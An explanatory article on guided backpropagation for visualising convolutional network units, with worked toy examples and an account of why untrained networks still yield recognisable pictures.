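# Guided backpropagation for visualising convolutional units, and testing its pictures against untrained networks

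## Convolutional units and the pictures drawn of them

Guided backpropagation produces an image showing which pixels of a photograph drive a chosen part of a convolutional neural network, a kind of program widely used to recognise objects in pictures. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as a modification of two slightly older methods. Its pictures are crisp and can look like drawings of what the network has learned. Judging whether they are requires understanding how such a network works and what the two older methods compute.

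### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. A layer applies a filter, which is a small set of weights, to every patch of its input, multiplying each weight by the pixel under it and adding the results. For example, suppose the image is a row of four grey pixels with brightnesses 1, 1, 5 and 2, and the filter has weights −1 and 1. The row contains three patches of two neighbouring pixels, and the filter gives 0, 4 and −3. It measures how much brighter the right-hand pixel is than the left-hand one, so the 4 marks the jump from 1 to 5. The layer then applies the ReLU, the function max(0, t), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so the outputs become 0, 4 and 0.

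These three numbers make up a channel, and each position in the channel is a unit. All units of a channel share one filter. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) note in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* that the units therefore respond most strongly to the same kind of pattern, each in its own place. A second filter with weights 1 and −1 produces a second channel, which responds to a drop in brightness. Its values are 0, −4, 3 before the ReLU and 0, 0, 3 after it. Many authors write "neuron" for a unit and "feature map" for a channel, and Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't trust your eyes* that "unit" often means a whole channel.

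Max-pooling shrinks a channel by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If one window covers all three positions, the first channel shrinks to 4 and the second to 3. A last step multiplies these by two more weights, say 2 and −1, and adds the products to get 8 − 3 = 5. In a classifier, this number is the score for one class. The network computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

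The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect it. In the toy network, a first-layer unit has a receptive field of two pixels, while the pooled values depend on all four. Receptive fields also grow with depth in real networks. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers and takes images 224 pixels wide. Yu and colleagues calculated that its receptive fields are 3 pixels wide in the first convolutional layer, 40 in the seventh and 196 in the last.

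Backpropagation uses the chain rule, applied from the score back to the pixels, to find how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In the toy network, the score changes by 2 per unit change in the first pooled value and by −1 per unit change in the second. At the pooling step, each of these numbers goes back to the position that supplied the maximum, and the other positions get zero. Both numbers pass through the ReLU unchanged because its input at those positions was positive (4 and 3). They are then multiplied by the filter weights, so the first channel contributes −2 to the second pixel and 2 to the third, and the second channel contributes −1 to the third pixel and 1 to the fourth. The totals for the four pixels are 0, −2, 1 and 1. Training uses the same procedure to find how an error depends on the weights, and then adjusts the weights. For a picture, the weights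 stay fixed and the calculation continues to the pixels.

### Why only first-layer filters can be viewed directly

A first-layer filter acts on pixels, so it can be printed as an image. In VGG-16, each first-layer filter has a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each of red, green and blue, like a tiny colour picture. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) explain in *Understanding How ConvNets See* that a unit in this layer responds most when the patch beneath it looks like the weights. In trained networks, many of these filters are striped edge detectors. Yu and colleagues report that the team behind AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest of 2012, inspected its first-layer filters to judge whether training had moved the weights away from randomness. Visual inspection works reasonably well at this depth because random weights look like static.

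This no longer works one layer up. The weights 2 and −1 in the toy network apply to the strength of the steepest rise and the strength of the steepest drop, and neither quantity has a colour or a place in the image. A filter in the last layers of VGG-16 has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights, spread over 512 channels of the layer below. They could be printed as 512 grey squares, but the meaning of each square would depend on every layer beneath it. Such a filter also doesn't stand for one fixed pattern of pixels. The units that the ReLU lets through and the positions that pooling selects differ from image to image, so the route from the pixels to the unit differs too.

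One remedy is to run a large set of images through the network and collect the patches that activate a channel most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with the nine strongest activations of each channel they showed. But a patch doesn't show which part of it activated the channel. The top patches for one fifth-layer channel had little in common, and only a pixel-level picture suggested that the channel was responding to grass in the background and not to the objects in front.

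### The gradient map and the deconvnet

Two methods for drawing that pixel-level picture appeared within weeks of each other in late 2013. Both start from one number inside the network and work back to the image.

The simpler is the gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed for class scores. Their argument starts from a classifier that merely multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds. There, the size of a pixel's weight gives the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

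S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to the image, taken at I₀.

One backward pass yields w. To draw it, Simonyan and colleagues discarded the signs and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The resulting map ranks pixels by how strongly a small change in them would change the score for that class in that image. To test whether the maps located the object, the group turned them into bounding boxes and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where their error was 46.4 per cent against the winner's 29.9. The network was trained without bounding boxes, so the maps do carry information about where objects are. But any map that falls on the object would do well in the contest, whatever the reason it falls there.

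Gradient maps tend to look noisy. Guerzhoy and Zhang attribute this to cancellation, since a pixel affects a score by many routes and can count as evidence for a cat eye in one position and against a cat eye in another. In the toy network, the third pixel receives 2 by one route and −1 by the other. It ends up with the same gradient as its neighbour, even though it is the brightest pixel and sits on the edge that drives the score.

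The deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus was designed for units in the hidden layers. It starts with an ordinary forward pass, during which the program notes the position of the maximum in every pooling window. Zeiler and Fergus call these records "switches". The program then sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one under study, and sends that one back down, repeating three operations until it reaches the pixels:

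1. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros elsewhere in the window.
2. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
3. Filter: apply the layer's own filters, flipped, to spread each value over the patch it came from.

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with backpropagation layer by layer. The filtering step is the same in both, and the deconvnet's switches do exactly what the derivative of max-pooling does. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks a value if the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet blocks a value if the value being passed back is itself negative, regardless of the ReLU's input.

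In the toy network, if we treat the final 5 as the activation of a unit one layer up and send it back, the first channel receives 10 and the second receives −5. The deconvnet sets the −5 to zero because it is negative, so the second channel does not appear in the picture.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| True gradient | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
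| Deconvnet | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

The numbers in the last row are larger because that calculation starts with the activation, 5, whereas the gradient starts with 1. Rescaling the picture for display removes this difference in size but not the change of pattern. The deconvnet's picture shows a clean edge between the second and third pixels, which is easier to read than the gradient. However, it misrepresents the unit's sensitivity, because it has a zero at the fourth pixel even though brightening that pixel would raise the unit's activation.

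Zeiler and Fergus justified the rule by arguing that the activations in each layer are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be either. In a footnote to the version published in 2014, they add that they had also tried using the forward pass to decide which values to block, as backpropagation does, and that the pictures were "significantly less clear". The clarity of the pictures therefore counted in the rule's favour from the start, although a picture can be clear to a human viewer without being accurate about the network.

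The switches are specific to one image, so the reconstruction resembles a small piece of that image, as Zeiler and Fergus observe. Springenberg and colleagues conclude that a deconvnet picture does not directly show learned features, because part of what the viewer recognises comes from the photograph. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) place the gradient and deconvnet methods in one family with guided backpropagation, which passes a value through a ReLU only if it meets both the gradient's condition and the deconvnet's.

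### One picture, two questions

Any of these methods can start from a hidden unit or from a class score. The resulting pictures look much alike, but one made from a hidden unit is meant to show what that unit responds to, while one made from a class score is meant to show why the network gave the input image that label.

Zeiler and Fergus give examples in which a network's strongest channel responds to one part of an image while the classification depends most on another. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded how the network's output changed. The strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. This can happen because a class score combines many channels, and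 the most active one need not have the most influence on it. Even a faithful picture of the text-detecting unit would therefore mislead anyone who took it to explain the label.

The terms used for these questions overlap. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, uses its title phrase for finding out what a part of a network responds to in general, and "attribution" for finding which part of a given example caused a given response. It notes that other authors have called attribution "feature visualization". A guided backpropagation picture of a hidden unit fits neither term neatly, because it concerns a unit but only on a single image. A claim about what the unit responds to in general therefore needs pictures from many images.

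Most of the later tests examine maps that explain class scores. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, whose tests became the standard ones, and Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied them in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes the tests as made for classification and then applies them to object detection, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies one of them to maps of a classifier's decision. The results are also relevant to hidden units, since the backward rule is the same, but they don't automatically carry over. In a network like VGG-16, a class score lies above fully connected layers, which mix all the channels over the whole image, whereas a convolutional unit has one filter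 and a limited receptive field.

The tests compare a trained network with an untrained one, which has the same layers, filter sizes and pooling windows but random weights that were never fitted to data. Nie and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues both drew these weights from a normal distribution centred on zero with its tails cut off. Adebayo and colleagues then repeated their tests with weights drawn uniformly from a range and got identical results.

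When a VGG-16 with random weights was given a photograph of a tabby cat, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient map produced only noise. A recognisable picture therefore does not by itself show that a unit has learned anything.

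## Making a guided backpropagation picture step by step

Springenberg and colleagues designed guided backpropagation for a network that has no max-pooling. The deconvnet works badly on such a network because the pooling switches are the only part of its backward pass that depends on the photograph. Without pooling, as *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out, the deconvnet shows only "average salient features" and does not explain individual images. That was enough for the first three layers, where Springenberg and colleagues drew one pattern per filter without a photograph. In higher layers, the deconvnet's pictures had no sharp, recognisable structure. The group thought this was because a unit there responds to many different-looking patterns, so no single picture can represent them all and the method has to start from a particular image.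 Guided backpropagation gets the missing information from the ReLUs, by recording which ones were on when the photograph went through the network.

### From a filter to a finished picture

The procedure makes a small picture for each of a filter's strongest responses:

1. Choose a layer and one of its filters.
2. Run a large set of images through the network and find the patches that activate the filter most strongly. Springenberg and colleagues used the top ten patches from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.
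3. Take one of these images, run it forward to the chosen layer, and record which ReLUs had a positive input.
4. Set every activation in the layer to zero except the one at the position of the strong response.
5. Send that activation back to the pixels, using the guided rule at every ReLU and the ordinary derivative everywhere else.
6. Crop the result to the unit's receptive field.
7. Rescale the values to the range of the display, and put the picture next to the patch it came from.

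Step 2 uses several patches because the single strongest response may not be typical. Zeiler and Fergus tracked the picture of each channel's strongest response during training, and it changed suddenly whenever a different image produced that response. However, top patches tend to resemble one another, which by itself makes their pictures look consistent.

Step 4 makes the picture specific to one unit. The number sent back can be the unit's activation or 1, since rescaling removes the difference.

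When guided backpropagation starts from several units at once, the resulting map can differ from the sum of their separate maps. With true gradients, the two are always equal. Suppose two units take input from the same hidden unit, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −2. If we compute their maps separately, the guided rule passes the signal of 1 and blocks the −2. If we compute them together, the signals add up to −1, which the rule blocks, so the hidden unit contributes nothing to the picture. Captum, an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, computes this joint version when a user selects a range of units.

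A picture of a whole channel, or of a group of channels, is therefore not an average of its units' pictures. Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, drew joint pictures for groups of channels in a VGG-16 and interpreted three of the groups as capturing the cabin, wheel and container of trucks. They grouped the channels by how similar their weights were, so the joint pictures may be close to the channels' separate pictures here.

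The crop in step 6 is as wide as the unit's receptive field, which depends on the filter widths and the strides (the number of positions a filter moves between patches). A filter k positions wide adds (k − 1) × d pixels to the receptive field, where d is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units in the layer below. This distance is the product of all the strides up to that layer. In the network of Springenberg and colleagues, the first filters are 11 pixels wide and have a stride of 4. The third layer adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels, the fourth adds 4 × 8 = 32 and the sixth adds 2 × 8 = 16. The second and fifth add nothing because their filters are one position wide, so a unit in the sixth layer has a receptive field 11 + 8 + 32 + 16 = 67 pixels wide. The same calculation gives 131 pixels for the ninth layer and 195 for the twelfth. The map is zero outside the receptive field, so cropping loses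 no information.

### Three rules for passing a ReLU

The gradient map, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation differ only at the ReLUs. Let a be the number that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, and let R be the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass. Each method then passes down either R or zero:

| Method | Passes R down if | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | a > 0 | R · [a > 0] |
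| Deconvnet | R > 0 | R · [R > 0] |
| Guided backpropagation | a > 0 and R > 0 | R · [a > 0] · [R > 0] |

The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 if it doesn't. Springenberg and colleagues justified the extra condition by noting that negative signals belong to neurons that decrease the activation of the unit under study. They regarded the condition as a guidance signal from the higher layers, which gave the method its name. Other researchers later reinvented the method as DeSaliNet, according to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020).

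In code, the rule takes one extra operation. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, applies a ReLU to the backward signal and then takes the ordinary derivative. Captum does these two steps in the reverse order. Both orders give the same result because the derivative of a ReLU is always 0 or 1.

Guided backpropagation applies its rule to the total signal at each ReLU, not to each path. If a hidden unit that is on receives 3 by one path and −1 by another, it passes on 2, so the inhibitory path still affects the picture. The finished map can also contain negative values, because the first-layer filters can have negative weights and there is no ReLU between them and the pixels. This makes two descriptions of the method slightly too strong, though they are still useful ways to think about it. McAllester (2017), in the lecture slides *Interpreting Deep Networks*,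 describes guided backpropagation as considering only those computation paths that activate the neuron "all along the activation path". *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) similarly interprets the displayed pixels as positive evidence all the way up the network.

### A two-pixel example

In the four-pixel network used earlier, guided backpropagation gives the same pattern as the deconvnet because every hidden unit with a positive backward signal is also on. To tell all three methods apart, we need a hidden unit that is off but has a positive weight to the unit above it.

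Take an image of two pixels with values (1, 2). Three hidden units each apply a filter to both pixels and then a ReLU. An upper unit multiplies their outputs by the weights 1, −2 and 3, adds the products and applies its own ReLU. We start the backward pass with the upper unit's activation, which is 1, so the signal R at each hidden unit equals the weight the upper unit gives to that unit's output.

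| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| ReLU input, a | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| ReLU output | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper weight, and so R | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Signal passed for the gradient | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Signal passed by the deconvnet | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Signal passed by guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The upper unit's value is 1 × 3 − 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1. To get each map, we multiply the filters by the signals that got through and add the results:

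- Gradient: 1 × (1, 1) − 2 × (−1, 1) = (3, −1)
- Deconvnet: 1 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (4, −2)
- Guided backpropagation: 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

The guided map is positive at the second pixel. Raising that pixel from 2 to 2.1 makes the ReLU inputs 3.1, 1.1 and −1.1, and the upper unit's value falls from 1 to 3.1 − 2.2 = 0.9. This matches the change calculated from the gradient, −1 × 0.1 = −0.1, but someone who read the guided map as a derivative would expect a rise to 1.1. The map's relative sizes are also misleading. Both pixels have the same value in the map, but raising the first pixel by 0.1 increases the unit's value by 0.3.

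In this example, the guided map shows only the excitation that reaches the upper unit through hidden unit 1. The second pixel contributes to that excitation, but it suppresses the upper unit more strongly through hidden unit 2, and the guided rule removes that suppression. The map is therefore not a derivative, and it doesn't predict what happens if a pixel changes. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation "do not compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version".

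This misreading is easy to make. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) used guided backpropagation to study networks that answer questions about images. It treated the words and pixels with the largest values as the most important, on the grounds that small changes in them would change the network's confidence the most. That reasoning is sound for the words, because the language part of those networks contained no ReLUs and so the method gave true gradients there. It can fail for the pixels, which did pass through ReLUs, for the reason shown in the two-pixel example.

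### The original experiments

Springenberg and colleagues tried the method on a network with twelve convolutional layers, conv1 to conv12, which shrinks each channel by using larger strides instead of pooling. After the network was trained on ImageNet, its highest-scoring class was wrong for 41.2 per cent of the validation images, compared with 40.7 per cent for AlexNet, which has more than six times as many parameters. Because the network classified images about as well as AlexNet, its units were a reasonable place to look for learned features.

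The group published guided backpropagation pictures for conv6 and conv9, based on the ten strongest patches for each filter. For higher layers, it compared pictures of the strongest activations made by ordinary backpropagation, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. Because the deconvnet needs switches, the group replaced the strides with 2 × 2 max-pooling after training. It reported a "striking difference" in image quality. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them.

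This comparison may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, because the network had learned its weights without pooling. The group raised this possibility and repeated the comparison on the last layer of Caffenet, a reference network that had max-pooling throughout its training. Guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures than the deconvnet, so the late addition of pooling is unlikely to fully explain the difference in the first comparison.

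All these comparisons started from class outputs. Conv12 has 1,000 channels, one for each ImageNet class, and the other two layers compared hold the class scores. The published figure shows only guided pictures for conv6 and conv9, the intermediate layers whose units are hardest to interpret by other means.

The evidence was also entirely visual. Springenberg and colleagues wrote that their method made reconstructions "significantly more accurate", but they didn't measure accuracy or show pictures from an untrained network, and their comparison figures contain only a few images. Their experiments therefore support the claim that guided pictures are cleaner, but they don't show how much of a picture comes from the learned weights rather than from the backward rule and the photograph. Grün and colleagues also judged by eye, using two photographs and a VGG-16, when they called guided backpropagation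 the sharpest of the methods they compared. The method already had a reputation by then, and *Towards Transparent AI Systems* introduced it as one that "has been shown to perform better" than deconvolution.

### Choices that change the picture

Two people who follow the same seven steps can get different pictures, because several details depend on the software or on personal preference.

The backward pass can start from the unit's value before or after its own ReLU. If the unit is on, as it always is for maximal-response patches with a positive response, the ReLU passes the starting signal unchanged and both choices give the same picture. If the unit is off, starting after the ReLU gives a blank map, while starting before it shows the unit's excitatory input. The choice therefore matters when the same photograph goes through a second network, where the corresponding unit may be off. Captum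 lets the user choose between a layer's input and its output. The user identifies the unit by its channel, row and column, counting from zero, so (4, 1, 2) means the fifth channel, second row and third column.

For a class, the corresponding choice is between the score and the probability that the softmax computes from it. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score when they generated images that represent a class, because a network can also raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the others. The same concern applies to a guided map, because a backward pass from the probability of "cat" also sends negative signals to the scores of all other classes, and these mix with the signal for "cat" before reaching the first ReLU below. Alber removes the softmax before computing any map.

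Making a picture for a class score also requires choosing whether to apply the guided rule to every ReLU in the network or only to those in the convolutional layers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tried both. For a convolutional unit in a network like VGG-16, the two versions are the same, since all the ReLUs beneath the unit belong to convolutional layers.

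#### Signs, colours and brightness

The finished map has three numbers for each pixel, one per colour, and each can be positive or negative. A signed display draws zero as mid-grey, positive values as lighter and negative values as darker, so an edge that goes from dark to light looks different from one that goes from light to dark. An absolute display discards the signs. For example, the maps (−1, 1) and (1, −1) represent opposite edges, but both become (1, 1), which could also be a uniform bright patch. Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute display, which is suitable for showing where a network is sensitive. The signed display keeps more of the information relevant to claims about which pattern a unit responds to most strongly.

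Rescaling hides how strong the signal was. If the program divides each map by its own largest absolute value, (1, 1) and (0.001, 0.001) produce identical pictures. Anyone comparing units, images or networks should therefore use one scale for all the pictures or state the largest raw value next to each. Contrast can also differ between figures in the same paper. Zeiler and Fergus note that they "artificially enhanced" the colour contrast in their figure of features changing during training. Printed size can also mislead. Springenberg and colleagues did not preserve the relative sizes of their conv6 and conv9 pictures, although a conv9 receptive field is almost twice as wide as a conv6 one.

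#### ReLUs that the software misses

Captum applies the guided rule by attaching a small function, called a hook, to every ReLU that the programmer has defined as a separate module. PyTorch also lets programmers call the ReLU as a plain function, but Captum can't attach a hook to such a call, so the ordinary gradient passes through. Captum's *FAQ* and documentation warn about this, but the code doesn't stop with an error. A network that mixes both kinds of ReLU produces a hybrid of guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, and one that uses only function calls produces a plain gradient map mislabelled as guided backpropagation. The two-pixel network can test for this problem if its ReLUs are written in the same way as those of the real network. The test gives (1, 1) if the guided rule is working and (3, −1) if it isn't.

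Reusing a module causes a different error. Some programmers define one ReLU module and call it at several points in the network. If a user selects that module to draw one of its units, they will generally get a unit from the module's last use, according to Captum's documentation. That unit may be in a much deeper layer than the user intended.

#### Networks with other activation functions

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* says that guided backpropagation makes sense for models that contain ReLUs. In a network without any, the software has no ReLU gradients to override, so it returns the ordinary gradient. McAllester's version of the rule covers any activation function s. It passes down R × s′(a) if R is positive, where s′ is the slope of s, and zero otherwise. With a ReLU, the slope is 0 or 1, which gives the usual guided rule.

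We can always compute the general formula, but the result is harder to interpret for activation functions other than the ReLU. A ReLU's output is never negative, so a negative weight to the unit above can only lower that unit's value. Some other activation functions have negative outputs, and an output of −2 with a weight of −3 contributes +6. The guided rule would block the signal of −3 and so remove a hidden unit that was raising the value. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* makes the related point that we can describe features as "activated" or "depressed" only if outputs are either positive or zero. The GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, also slopes downwards for sufficiently negative inputs, so a positive signal can turn negative as it passes through. A guided picture from such a network needs to come with the exact rule used to make it.

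### Why a first-layer picture is just the filter

For an active unit in the first convolutional layer, guided backpropagation produces a picture of the unit's filter. Suppose the unit applies the filter w to a patch x and has the value max(0, w · x). If w · x is positive, a starting signal of 1 passes through the unit's ReLU unchanged. There are no other ReLUs between the unit and the pixels, so the only remaining step is to multiply the signal by w. The map is therefore w inside the patch and zero everywhere else.

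The photograph affects this result only by determining whether the unit is on. The ten patches that produce a first-layer filter's strongest responses therefore all give the same picture, however different the patches look. The gradient map and the deconvnet also give that picture, because all three rules agree when a and R are both positive. An untrained filter still looks like static, so at this layer guided backpropagation doesn't make random weights look meaningful.

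One layer up, the photograph begins to matter. Leaving out the constants that each layer adds before its ReLU, a second-layer unit that is on has the value

Σ vᵢⱼ · max(0, wᵢ · xⱼ),

where wᵢ is the i-th first-layer filter, xⱼ is the patch at position j, and vᵢⱼ is the weight that connects the two to the upper unit. The sum runs over all filters and all positions that the unit covers. Under the guided rule, the part of the map that belongs to patch j is

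Σ max(0, vᵢⱼ) · [wᵢ · xⱼ > 0] · wᵢ,

where this sum runs over the filters only. The program places the result for each patch at its position and adds the values where patches overlap. Nie and colleagues derive a formula of this form for the class score of a network with one convolutional layer.

In this formula, the picture is a weighted sum of first-layer filters. The factor max(0, vᵢⱼ) comes from the weights of the second-layer unit and ensures that no filter enters the sum with its sign reversed. The condition in brackets depends on the photograph and keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch, meaning those that resemble it at least slightly.

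In the two-pixel example, only one filter passed both conditions, so the map was that filter, (1, 1). Maps from real networks add up many more filters. A second-layer unit in VGG-16 covers 3 × 3 positions and 64 filters, giving 576 possible terms. A unit in the conv2 layer of the all-convolutional network covers only one position but combines up to 96 filters. Averaging over filters therefore begins at the second layer. Because the choice of filters depends on the photograph, their average can resemble it even if each filter alone looks like random noise.

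## Why an untrained network also draws a recognisable picture

Nie and colleagues proved that when a guided backpropagation picture adds up random first-layer filters, the sum approaches the photograph as the number of filters grows.

### Filters that fire lean towards the patch

A filter w fires on a patch x if w · x is positive, which means that the angle between them, as vectors, is less than 90°. Every filter that fires therefore has a positive component along the patch. When these filters are added together, those components build up, while the components perpendicular to the patch mostly cancel because they point in every direction.

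Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, illustrate this with eight filters in two dimensions. In a numerical version, each patch has two pixels, and eight filters of length 1 point at 22.5°, 67.5°, 112.5° and so on around the circle. If a patch points at 10°, the filters within 90° of it are those at −67.5°, −22.5°, 22.5° and 67.5°. Their vertical parts cancel in pairs, and their horizontal parts add up to 2 × 0.924 + 2 × 0.383 = 2.61. The sum points at 0°, only 10° away from the patch. The cosine of that angle is 0.985, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one.

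The same four filters fire for every patch between −22.5° and 22.5°, so with eight filters the direction of the sum can be off by up to 22.5°. With sixteen equally spaced filters, the largest error is 11.25°. In two dimensions, there is always some filter that resembles the patch on its own. Real filters have 27 weights or more, and a random one hardly ever resembles a given patch, but the sum of the filters that fire still resembles it.

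Computing a real picture also involves multiplying each filter by a backward signal. Suppose unit A, one layer up, gives the four firing filters the weights −1, 1, −1 and 1, in order from −67.5° to 67.5°, and unit B gives them the opposite weights. For each unit, the gradient adds all four filters with their signs, while guided backpropagation keeps only the two with positive weights.

| | Direction for A | Cosine with patch | Direction for B | Cosine with patch |
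|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 90° | 0.17 | −90° | −0.17 |
| Guided backpropagation | 22.5° | 0.98 | −22.5° | 0.84 |

The two units have opposite weights, so their gradients are exact opposites. Neither gradient looks much like the patch, but both guided maps do.

### The proof for a random network

Nie and colleagues' theorem concerns a network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. The proof was corrected in 2020 after Leon Sixt found an error in the original.

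For one patch x, the guided map has the same form as for a second-layer unit, the sum over all filters of

max(0, vᵢ) · [wᵢ · x > 0] · wᵢ,

where vᵢ is the weight from the filter's output to the class score. When N is large, this sum is close to N times the average term. Because vᵢ and wᵢ are independent, the average of the product is the product of two averages, which we can work out separately.

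The average of the firing filters comes from splitting w into a part along the patch and the parts at right angles to it. Whether the filter fires depends only on the part along the patch. The other parts are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. The part along the patch is a normal variable that counts only when it is positive, and its average is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. Therefore

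average of [w · x > 0] · w = c/√(2π) · x/‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.

The average of max(0, v) is also c/√(2π), for the same reason. Multiplying the two gives c²/(2π) · x/‖x‖, which is the patch at a different scale. The last step puts these rescaled patches back in their places. Away from the border, every pixel belongs to the same number of patches, so the map is proportional to the photograph if all patches have the same length. The result does not depend on the chosen class, and it depends on the random weights only through the constant c, which disappears when the program rescales the picture.

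The plain gradient multiplies each filter by v instead of max(0, v). Since v averages zero, so does the product, leaving only random noise around zero. Nie and colleagues show that this noise contains a trace of the photograph but hides it in an image of realistic size. The deconvnet uses max(0, v), but it also includes the filters that did not fire, and the average of all filters is zero. Guided backpropagation therefore needs both conditions to redraw the photograph. The forward condition selects filters that correlate positively with the patch, and the backward condition prevents the sum from subtracting half of them.

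The assumption of equal patch lengths is false for most photographs, but the picture is still easy to recognise without it. The formula then divides each patch by its own length, so a faint patch comes out about as strong as a bright one, and the result is the photograph with its intensity evened out from place to place. The independence assumption is safe for a single untrained layer, doubtful in deeper networks, and false in trained ones.

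### When the plain gradient is not just noise

The result for the gradient depends on the backward weights being positive as often as negative. Adebayo and colleagues give an example in which these weights are all equal. Their network applies one random 3 × 3 filter and a ReLU, then adds up all the outputs, so every unit receives the backward signal 1. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine units around it are on.

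A one-dimensional example with the pixels 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and a filter with weights 2 and −1 shows the consequence. The filter fires everywhere except on the patch (1, 5), where its response is −3. The gradient, excluding the two end pixels, is 1, 1, −1, 2, 1, 1. It is constant in the flat regions and changes only at the edge. Guided backpropagation gives the same map here because no backward signal is negative. An edge can therefore appear in a picture even if the network has only one filter with arbitrary weights.

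Real untrained networks do have backward signals of both signs, but their gradients can still be stronger on the object than on the background. *ConwayNet* (2026) reports that in networks without lateral inhibition, where neighbouring units suppress each other, the gradient of the correct class was typically about twelve times as strong per pixel on the object as on the background before training, and about three times as strong after. In untrained networks with lateral inhibition, it was typically about eight times as strong. An untrained network's gradient map may therefore be brightest on the object even if it shows no recognisable pattern.

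### Why local connections matter

The number of filters needed depends on their size. Nie and colleagues derive an upper bound proportional to p/ε², where p is the number of weights in a filter and ε is the acceptable error. For filters of 3 × 3 × 3 weights and an error of 0.1, they put the bound at about a thousand. This bound is for a single patch. Real networks need fewer filters because patches overlap and the errors at a pixel partly cancel.

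The theorem's assumptions also let us estimate how noisy the whole picture will be. For one patch, the signal is N · c²/(2π) and the total scatter is about √(Np) · c²/2, so the scatter is π√(p/N) times the signal. Once we allow for the overlap, the ratio of noise to signal is about

π · √(d/H),

where d is the number of values in the input image and H is the number of hidden units. The picture is clear if the layer has many more units than the image has values. Convolutional layers meet this condition easily, because they reuse each small filter at thousands of positions.

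Nie and colleagues compared a random convolutional network with a random fully connected one, using a photograph of a tabby cat. The convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 weights and a stride of 2. In this network, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. In the fully connected network, which had 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. They then varied the size of both networks, shrinking the image to 64 × 64 pixels for the fully connected one to keep the computation manageable. Even with 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

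| Random network | Input values, d | Hidden units, H | Estimated noise ÷ signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 256 filters | 150,528 | about 3,000,000 | 0.7 |
| Convolutional, 64 filters | 150,528 | about 760,000 | 1.4 |
| Fully connected | 150,528 | 4,096 | 19 |
| Fully connected, small image | 12,288 | 70,000 | 1.3 |

The estimate agrees with the large difference between the first and third rows. The second and fourth rows have about the same estimate, although the convolutional picture looked better. It may have looked better partly because it has twelve times as many pixels, so a viewer's eye averages out more of the noise.

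The 256 filters have 37,632 weights in total. A fully connected layer with the same number of hidden units would need more than 450 billion, which is why this kind of recovery is a practical concern for convolutional networks in particular.

Arora, Liang and Ma (2015), in *Why are deep nets reversible*, had found the same condition in a simpler setting. They multiplied a list of m numbers by a random matrix to get n numbers, then multiplied the result by the matrix's transpose. This returns each original number multiplied by a sum of squared weights, which accumulate because they are never negative. The other numbers also contribute to each result, but through products of unrelated weights, which have both signs and largely cancel. The relative error is of the order of √(m/n), so recovery works if the middle layer (n) is much larger than the input (m).

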